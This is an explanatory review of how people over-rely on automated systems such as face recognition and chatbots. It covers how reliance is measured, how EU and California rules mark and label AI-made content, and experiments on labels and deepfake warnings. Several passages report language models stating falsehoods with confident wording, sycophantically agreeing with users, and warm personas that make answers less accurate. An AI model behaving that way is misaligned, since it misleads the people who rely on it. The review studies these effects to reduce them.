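# Reducing unwarranted trust in automated systems: disclosure, human review and the right to contest

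## How unwarranted trust arises and how it is measured

People act on the answers, scores, matches and recommendations of automated systems in police work, medicine, law, banking and everyday searching. Trust in such a system is unwarranted when it goes beyond what the system's reliability supports, and the usual consequence is that someone accepts a wrong result. Researchers have studied this since the computer-based decision aids of the early 1980s. Lawmakers, courts and designers have introduced countermeasures, including labels on AI-made content, notices that one is dealing with a machine, mandatory human review and procedures for contesting a decision. Whether any of them appears to work depends on what one measures, and some obvious measures are misleading.

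A recent case from Kentucky shows how such an error happens. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after face recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. Osorio is suing a Florence Police Department detective, whom he accuses of relying on the match alone. The complaint says the department's own policy treats a match only as an investigative lead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". No court has yet decided what the detective did. If the complaint is accurate, the software matched the wrong man,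 and the detective made a second mistake by acting on the match without finding out where Osorio had been.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. Professionals in other fields also place unwarranted trust in automated systems. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, had made up.

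### Trust, reliance and the two ways to go wrong

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. People can have either without the other. A clerk who doubts a risk score may follow it anyway for lack of time, and someone who claims to trust a chatbot greatly may still check everything it says. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. A questionnaire that measured only trust would have shown the improvement in confidence but missed the lack of change in reliance.

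Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Under-reliance can do as much damage. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a train accident at Baltimore as a case in which operators trusted their control systems too little. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, and many researchers add that the person must be able to tell the two apart. Someone who accepts everything from a system that has not yet failed makes no errors, but they are not exercising judgement and will also accept the system's output when it is wrong.

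Automation bias is the tendency to accept a result because a machine produced it, and to stop looking for contrary evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance among several. A person may also accept a wrong answer because of a deadline, or because the answer looks plausible and the subject is unfamiliar. Trust manipulation, finally, is design or presentation that raises trust in a system beyond what its reliability warrants. The term covers effects that nobody intended. A company may give its chatbot a cheerful manner simply because customers like it, and the customers may then believe the chatbot more than they should. (Some laws ban manipulative design outright.)

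### What inflates trust

Confident wording is probably the cue that researchers have measured best. A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, so readers can't detect the error from the prose alone. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train models partly on human ratings, and Ibrahim and colleagues point to evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct.

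Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *REL-A.I.*, studied how such wording affects reliance in nine user studies with 450 participants. In a trivia game, players see a question and only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", with the answer hidden. They then either rely on the agent or decide to look the answer up later. Relying earns points if the agent is right and loses points if it is wrong, while looking the answer up scores zero. Players can judge only by the phrasing, the subject and their experience with the agent, which isolates the effect of presentation. Because they never see the answer, the game measures willingness to rely in general and cannot show whether they would have spotted a wrong answer.

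*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that players relied on 95% of the expressions of certainty from a mostly confident agent and just under 10% of the expressions of doubt from a hesitant one. They relied on phrases in between, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", about five percentage points more often when the hesitant agent used them than when the confident agent did. Listeners seem to judge a phrase against how the speaker usually talks, so the effect of the same hedge varies with the speaker.

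Confident wording does harm only when the answer is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) therefore estimates risk by multiplying the share of confidently worded answers that people rely on, about 65% on average across the languages tested, by the rate at which a model words wrong answers confidently. The estimated risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both models from 2024. This calculation assumes that people accept a confident answer equally often whether it is true or false, which overstates the risk for anyone who knows the subject. A developer can lower the risk by making the model err less or by making it sound less certain when it errs.

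According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and, in turn, rely on it 30% more. The 2024 version suggests a smaller direct effect. In that study, 50 participants played a game with two agents that differed only in that one began half its replies with a greeting. The greetings raised reliance by 1.68% on average, and "I'm happy to help!" raised it by 2.87%. The 30% was the difference in reliance between players who rated the greeting agent's competence high and those who rated it low. Players gave these ratings after the game, so some may have judged the agent competent because they had relied on it. The larger set of studies published in 2025 may contain a stronger direct effect. In the 2024 figures, the large differences in reliance were associated with perceived competence, to which friendliness contributed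 only a little.

Warmth throughout a conversation has a clearer effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. One group had a neutral chatbot, and the other had one that added emojis, enthusiasm and a friendly sign-off to the same answers. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. The estimate for right answers was almost as large, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, not just when it was wrong. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), by contrast, found little difference whether or not the AI was warm or tailored its arguments to participants. Between 38% and 44% of them went from approving the experts' position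 to rejecting it after talking with the AI.

Warmth can also make answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models with extra training for warmth gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models on tests of factual knowledge, medical reasoning and resistance to conspiracy theories. A warmer manner can therefore increase trust in a model while making it less reliable.

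Other human-like cues include the word "I", expressions of empathy, follow-up questions, typing indicators and text that appears word by word as though someone were composing it. Ibrahim and colleagues add sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with what the user already believes. Users have little reason to check a belief when an apparently knowledgeable system agrees with it.

People tend to trust a risk score or a match percentage because it looks like the result of a calculation, and they expect machines to calculate well. The closest evidence from the trivia game is that players relied on confident replies to mathematics questions 90% of the time, against 83% for law, and the gap persisted when the replies were worded with doubt. Zhou and colleagues suspect that people are still influenced by beliefs they formed using older technology, such as calculators. Whether the extra reliance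 is a mistake depends on the system. It was poorly founded in 2024 but may be sounder now, because current models are extremely good at mathematics. It is harder to defend when the number is a score for how closely two photographs resemble each other.

These cues would matter less if checking an answer took no effort. People weigh that effort against what they stand to gain, and for most answers the gain looks small. Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages their participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a source other than an AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended far more on the person than on the question, and participants who already trusted chatbots checked less. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether participants checked. Opening more web pages did not predict a correct answer either, but the study's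 design may partly explain this. The researchers had picked the chatbot's false answers from the most common errors in search results, so a hurried search could easily turn up the same error.

### Two error rates

Since people can fail in two directions, measuring reliance takes two numbers:

Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

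Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. A user accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, so the under-reliance rate is 10% and the over-reliance rate is 70%. The user gets 78 decisions right, 72 by accepting good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice. Rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one because there are only two possible answers.

Now suppose the designer adds a warning that makes the user more suspicious of everything and lowers both acceptance rates by 20 points. Over-reliance falls from 70% to 50%, but the number of correct decisions also drops, to 66. If the designer instead helps the user recognise errors, the acceptance rates change to 88% and 40%, and the number of correct decisions rises to about 82.

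| Situation | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | All outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User without help | 72 | 14 | 86 | 78 |
| Warning that lowers both rates | 56 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| Measure that helps to spot errors | 70.4 | 8 | 78.4 | 82.4 |
| User who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

Overall acceptance falls under both interventions, so a fall in acceptance does not by itself show success. In the bottom row, a user who accepts everything makes more correct decisions than one who exercises some judgement, because the second user rejects 8 good recommendations to catch 6 bad ones. The count of correct decisions can therefore favour blind acceptance, so the two error rates must be reported with it.

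If a system is right 80% of the time, it produces four right outputs for every wrong one. A countermeasure against unwarranted trust therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if it lowers acceptance of wrong outputs by more than four times as many percentage points as it lowers acceptance of right ones. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the factor is 19, so blanket warnings do more harm as systems improve.

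The analysis so far treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. The indiscriminate warning in the example prevents 4 wrong acceptances but causes 16 wrong rejections, so it is worth having if accepting a wrong output does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one. That is plausibly true when a false match could send someone to jail, but not when the output answers a trivia question.

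In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in participants' belief that a question was too hard for the chatbot was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but only about a fifth of the odds when it was right. General trust in chatbots showed the opposite pattern. Participants who were more familiar with how chatbots work did better when the chatbot was wrong and did not do detectably worse when it was right. A useful countermeasure should produce this pattern, but the finding is a correlation, and teaching people about chatbots might not reproduce it.

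### What studies actually count

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, selected from 729 results in a search of two databases for work published since 2018. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. This imbalance matters because the indiscriminate warning would have looked successful in a study that measured only over-reliance.

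Eight of the experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement is easy to count, but it includes people who already held the same view as well as those the AI persuaded. To separate them, most recent experiments ask participants to decide on their own, then show them the advice and let them revise. This design allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases in which the person and the AI began with the same answer, since these don't show whether the advice influenced the person.

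These experiments may understate over-reliance because they make people answer before seeing the advice, which is known to reduce it. Outside the laboratory, advice usually arrives before the person has formed an opinion. Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or online crowd workers and that 7 used a simulated AI, so the results may not hold for detectives or doctors.

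These measures are even harder to apply to conversations. A chatbot's answer may be partly right, a user may adopt its framing while rejecting its conclusion, and a request for career advice has no single correct answer to check against. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a model's text users keep in their own writing, recording whether users verify claims, and planting known errors to see who catches them. Studies of good systems will probably have to plant errors anyway, because a system that is right 98% of the time gives only two wrong outputs in a hundred, far too few for a stable over-reliance rate. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) instead links five patterns in how people interact with a chatbot to measured over-reliance, as a first step towards detecting it while it happens.

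### Where a countermeasure can act

A countermeasure can act on the content or display of advice, at the decision, or after it. The EU's AI Act calls whoever develops a system the provider and whoever uses it in their work the deployer. The provider controls much of the content and display, while the deployer organises the decision and what follows it.

Marks and labels disclose where content came from. A mark is a machine-readable signal in a file showing that AI made or altered it, and a visible label gives people the same information. A notice that one is talking to a machine serves a similar purpose. None of these indicates whether the content is correct. A label looks the same on a true statement as on a false one, so there is a real risk that it will raise or lower people's acceptance of both.

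Designers can vary how a system presents its advice from one output to the next. They can add a warning, a statement of uncertainty, an explanation or links to sources, or make the wording less confident and friendly. These signals can help people tell good outputs from bad ones only to the extent that they correspond to the system's actual errors.

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice when making a decision, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Human review gives an automated output to a person who has the power to change it, often before it takes effect. The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. It is as ambiguous as the acceptance rate, because a low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewer is inattentive. Professional reviewers make errors both by accepting wrong outputs and by changing correct ones.

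After a decision is made, contestability matters most. It is the property of a system and its procedures that lets affected people challenge an output and have it corrected. These people often know something that the system and the reviewer did not. Osorio, for example, knew where he had been when someone presented the check, but he had already been in jail by the time he could challenge the decision. Contestability is usually measured by the reversal rate, the share of contested decisions that change on appeal, which leaves out every wrong decision that nobody contested.

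## How AI-made content is marked and labelled

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded high street and posts the result on a social network. Ideally, the generator puts a hidden mark in the file, the platform's software finds it, and viewers see a label saying that AI made the picture. If any step fails, viewers see what looks like an ordinary photograph. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can carry out these steps in a way that satisfies EU law.

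### From the generator to the viewer

The Code calls for two marks on most images, because neither is good enough alone. One is in the metadata, the information stored alongside a picture, such as the date and the camera model. The generator records that AI made the picture, adds the time, and signs the record cryptographically, so anyone can check who issued the record and whether it has been changed. The Code does not name a technology for this, but according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, C2PA is the only existing one that fits the description. C2PA is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are also called Content Credentials.

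A signature can show that a record has been altered, but not that one is missing. A screenshot, for example, copies the picture without the record. The Code therefore also requires a watermark, which is harder to separate from the picture.

The watermark is a pattern of changes to the picture that are too slight for people to see. The generator can add it while making the picture or afterwards. Signatories have to build marks that survive compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. Heavy distortion can still make the pattern undetectable, and people can attack it. They can also copy a watermark onto a real photograph, which might let them pass the photograph off as a fake.

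Plain text is harder to mark because it cannot carry metadata. Its watermark has to be in the choice of words, so paraphrasing or translating the text can remove the watermark. The Code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. It also lets companies limit access to their text detectors to verified experts, since the results may mislead.

A detector reports whether a file contains a mark and of which kind. Watermark detectors usually recognise only one technique, so a negative result means that the generator of the company whose detector was used probably did not make the picture, or that the mark is gone. It is not evidence that a camera took the picture, and someone who doesn't know where the picture came from has to try one company's detector after another. Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance by publicly indicating in each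 file which detector to use. They must also offer detection for free, though small companies may charge heavy users some fees. In August 2026 Indicator, an investigative publication, reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

Forensic detection looks for traces that generators leave even in unmarked pictures. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider it mature enough to meet the law's requirements, so the Code makes it optional.

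Few people will run a detector on a picture they scroll past, so in practice the platform's software has to check uploaded files and determine whether to label them. A platform may read one kind of metadata and ignore another. In an example from IPTC, Meta had recorded the origin of pictures from its AI in a metadata field that IPTC maintains. Instagram recognised the pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every test image and video from OpenAI's models.

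The Code prescribes a label consisting mainly of the letters "AI". The EU offers free icons that add the word "generated" or "modified", because people in user tests noticed and understood these versions better. This does not show that labels change what viewers believe. Viewers must be able to see the label without clicking on anything. In a video, it should reappear at intervals where possible, because people join late and share clips. Audio-only recordings need an audible notice. Signatories should preferably embed the label in the content, because a label shown only in an app's interface is lost when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere.

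Viewers see a label on an AI-made picture only if the picture is marked, the mark survives, the mark is detected and the label is displayed. If each of these four steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of AI-made pictures (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would reach viewers with a label.

### How much platforms label

Platforms can also ask uploaders to disclose their use of AI. This works for content from any generator, marked or not, but it relies on the honesty of people who may have something to lose by disclosing it. Automatic labelling works without the uploader's honesty, but only if the generator added a mark and the file still contains it. Neither method identifies AI-made content when the generator adds no mark and the uploader doesn't disclose it.

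Platforms are experimenting with both labelling by creators and labelling by the platform itself. Hutchinson reported in December that Instagram is putting more of the duty on creators (*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). A month earlier, Hutchinson described a test in which X detects and tags posts that AI may have generated (*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). YouTube already labels AI videos whether or not their creators disclose them, according to Constantin (*AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, 2026).

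Advertisers seem to disclose very little. In *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged about one file in eleven as containing AI-made media. Of these 3,379 files, 2 disclosed it. Some of the flags may be wrong, but hardly enough to change the overall finding. The result is difficult to reconcile with Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*, which reports that Meta has scanned and labelled all AI-made ads since 1 June 2026, with no way for advertisers to opt out. Perhaps many of the ads were older, or Meta's labels did not show up in the files that Resemble AI examined.

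The most informative tests use content that the researchers made themselves and therefore know is AI-made. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram did better than before. Whether a label appeared depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload.

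Other researchers have counted labels on content already in circulation. AI Forensics did this for search results on TikTok and Instagram in 2025. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation, studied misinformation on large platforms in Europe and found that AI had generated about a quarter of the misinformation on TikTok and a fifth on YouTube. Its summary, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, reports how much of that AI-generated material had a visible label.

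| Study | What it counted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | The publication's own AI posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | The publication's own AI posts on the same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% (images) |
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI imagery in search results | TikTok about half, Instagram 23% (of only 13 posts) |
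| Science Feedback, 2026 | AI-generated misinformation in Europe | 16.5% |
| Rijo, 2026 | Ad files that Resemble AI flagged | 0.06% |

The two audits used well-known generators and made no attempt to deceive, so they tested labelling under favourable conditions. The lower figure for misinformation is consistent with people who spread falsehoods avoiding labels, but differences between the samples could also explain it. The audits and the misinformation study predate the legal duties that began in August 2026, so they cannot show whether those duties have helped. None of these figures measures how often platforms put an AI label on a genuine photograph.

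At such rates, a viewer can infer little from a missing label. Suppose AI made 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed, and the platform labels a third of those and no real photographs. About 93 pictures would then have no label, and about 13 of them, or one in seven, would be AI-made, compared with one in five across the whole feed. Even if the platform labelled two thirds of the AI-made pictures, about one unlabelled picture in 13 would be AI-made.

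### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made content and deployers to label some of it. It also requires notices about chatbots and about systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by their biometric data. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and providers may take costs into account.

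Providers need not mark standard edits or changes that leave the material substantially as it was. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the main test is whether the meaning, style or intent changes. Grammar corrections, translations and noise reduction in recordings need no mark, but text summaries and face replacements do. The duty does not cover source code, very short outputs or plain sensor readings, such as a smart meter's record of consumption. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

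A deployer must label deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include subjects that could plausibly exist. Content can be a deep fake even if nobody intends to deceive. For example, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff is a deep fake, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers can't see it. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the credits.

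A newspaper that published the picture of the flooded high street as news would have to label it, but a private person who posted it for fun would not, because the Act does not treat personal, non-professional users as deployers. A social network that only passed the picture on would not be a deployer either. If a private person posted the picture on such a network, Article 50 would require the provider of the generator to add a hidden mark, but would not require anyone to show viewers a label. The guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, partly fills this gap by requiring the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and listing labelling as one possible measure.

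These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, under the same amending law that delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Deep fakes made before 2 August need no label, but an AI-written text on a matter of public interest does if its publisher released it after that date, even if the AI wrote it earlier. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

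Neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding. The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Those that don't sign must justify their own methods and can expect more questions from regulators, so the law firm Paul Weiss considers signing "likely the clearest route". The Code asks for low error rates but sets no figure, and signatories may test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

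### The exception for reviewed text

Deployers must also label AI-written or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. They can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it, but this exception does not apply to deep fakes.

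There is a good argument for treating text this way. Readers of a news article mostly need to know whether it is accurate, and a competent editor who checks the facts does more for accuracy than a label about the article's origin. The exception also makes the label more informative. If publishers follow the rule and add no voluntary labels, a label means that AI wrote or altered the article and nobody properly reviewed it, which is a better reason for caution than AI authorship alone.

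As the rules are written, a nominal human review does not remove the duty to label. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as a minimum. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't count. In one of its examples of a failed review, a second AI system edits an article and a person then checks only the grammar. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the duty to label returns.

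Proving that a review was nominal is difficult. Media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories of the Code need a written policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review, but the Code explicitly exempts them from documenting individual reviews. The "documented workflows" that Paul Weiss says the exception requires therefore describe how review is supposed to happen and are no evidence that anyone read a particular article.

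If a website published 200 AI-written articles a day under one editor, the editor would have 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, too little to check the facts in most of them. The site could still show an inspector a policy and a responsible person. The inspector would have to infer from the volume, login records or errors in the articles that the review was cursory. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but a reader who sees no label has little reason to suspect that one is missing. In practice, the site can therefore use a nominal review to avoid labelling, at least until someone investigates. A short record for each article, with the reviewer's name, the time spent and the facts checked, would make this harder, but the Code leaves such records optional.

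### California and other jurisdictions

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It covers generators that have more than a million monthly users and are accessible in California. As in the EU, providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content and offer a free detection tool. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that wrote the Code's marking rules call the two regimes aligned. But California's detection tool only has to handle images, video and audio, whereas the EU's rules also cover text.

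The two laws differ more on visible labels. California requires providers to let users add one (Morgan Lewis, 2026), while the EU requires professional deployers to label deep fakes. A user in California who wants to mislead people can decline to add the label, which leaves the hidden mark as the main safeguard.

California goes further than Article 50 in regulating platforms. From 1 January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853* requires large platforms to check whether the content they distribute contains provenance data in a widely adopted format. This requirement addresses the step at which Indicator's test pictures often lost their labels, though it will not help with files that have already lost their marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must let users add a hidden disclosure to what they record. If enough people use these disclosures, viewers could look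 for evidence that a photograph is genuine instead of relying on the absence of an AI label.

China, India and New York also require labels on some advertisements, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*.

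## What labels do to belief, persuasion and sharing

Suppose the picture of the flooded high street does reach viewers with a label saying that AI made it. If the picture was their only evidence of a flood, they no longer have a reason to believe there was one. The same label on an article arguing for better flood defences doesn't change how good its reasons and figures are, although a reader who knows that AI systems can invent facts may want to check them. A label about origin should therefore matter a great deal for pictures and recordings that people treat as evidence of an event, and much less for arguments. The experiments broadly fit this pattern, but participants also drew conclusions about truth from labels that were only about origin.

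### Arguments and news articles

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether a label makes a political argument less persuasive. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Everyone then read a message in favour of the policy, written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

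The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. Only older participants responded less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

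These conditions favoured persuasion. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and the word "expert" on the label may have reassured readers. They also corrected factual errors in the messages, so participants who changed their minds were not clearly making a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that a label does not stop AI-written arguments from persuading people, but it does not show whether a label would help them resist a bad argument.

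A label can still make a text seem less accurate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Both groups read the same text, so errors in it cannot explain the difference. The label also reduced readers' interest in learning more about the policy, but did not change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

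Part of the reason for the lost credibility may be that a bare label doesn't say how much of the work the AI did, and readers overestimate it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people doubted such headlines even when the headlines were true or a human had written them, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole article. A second result from Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. The label was less damaging among the half of their participants who first read a short text about what generative AI is and how news producers use it, although the researchers had expected the text to make the label more damaging.

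### Deepfakes with a warning

A faked confession is worthless as evidence, so a warning that a video is fake should cancel its effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether it does in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, Americans read about a fictional local official, John Carter, and watched a one-minute video. Some saw a deepfake in which he seemed to admit to taking a bribe, others saw a real recording of an actor speaking the same lines, and a control group saw the real recording with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

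Before the video, participants received no warning, a generic warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. They then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The control group averaged −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real recording |
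|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, the difference was 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. In the third experiment's video, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The share of participants who believed in her guilt because of the deepfake fell from 88% without a warning to 56% with one.

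The video influenced even some participants who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 participants who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The generic warning lowered the deepfake's guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, but it did not make participants any more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered the rating for the real recording. That drop was smaller, but the experiment was too small to establish that the warnings affected the two videos differently. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from general suspicion, which also weakens genuine evidence. The specific warning had a similar drawback when the researchers deliberately put it on the real recording, because it made people more inclined to think the recording was a deepfake.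 Someone who wants to escape responsibility for a real video could exploit this by calling it fake.

A general warning also does little to help people find the fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) told 365 people in Britain that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake (*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*). Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random.

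Clark and Lewandowsky point out a weakness in their design. Carter was a fictional character, and the deepfake was a fiction within the story. Some participants may have reasoned like a film audience, who would take a character's on-screen confession as proof of guilt within the plot. Nobody's written explanation showed such confusion, but the researchers could not rule it out. If it did affect the results, the experiments overstate how far people would rely on a flagged deepfake of a real politician.

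In a follow-up study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning works better when the person in the deepfake also seems untrustworthy. They ran two experiments in Britain, each with 1,250 people. In a deepfake podcast clip, a witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction each lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the warning lowered them less when the introduction had discredited the witness. Together they removed only about half of the video's effect.

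The first experiment had tried a subtler approach, giving the witness an Indian accent because earlier research suggested that British listeners would trust her less. They trusted her more, perhaps because flaws in a synthetic voice are easier to hear in a familiar accent. The researchers acknowledge that it would be unfair to attack the character of a real person who never spoke the words.

The effect may persist because a warning discredits one account of what happened without supplying another. If the politician was not driving, participants had no idea who was, so they may have kept relying on the only answer they had. Spearing and colleagues draw this idea from research on corrections of false news. If this explanation is right, a warning should work better alongside the true story, but their experiments did not test that.

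### True claims with AI pictures

Most of these experiments used a single item that was either fake or accurate, so they could not show whether labels help people tell true from false. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, varied the truth of the claim and the origin of the picture separately. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts. Twelve posts had AI-made pictures, half with true claims and half with false ones. The other twelve paired true and false claims with human-made pictures. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on all the AI-made pictures and only on those. A third saw incorrect labelling on one in three posts.

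Labels slightly helped people reject false claims with AI-made pictures, as lawmakers would hope. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it had none. But the groups shown labels were also less willing to believe true claims with AI-made pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Their belief in true claims with human-made pictures did not change detectably. People seem to have read a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as some reassurance that the claim was true, even when a third of the labels were wrong.

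To measure how well participants told true claims from false ones, the researchers used a standard index called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means a person believes true and false claims equally often. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. At the participants' average level of caution, these averages correspond to believing roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The labels did little harm overall, but they did not improve people's judgement.

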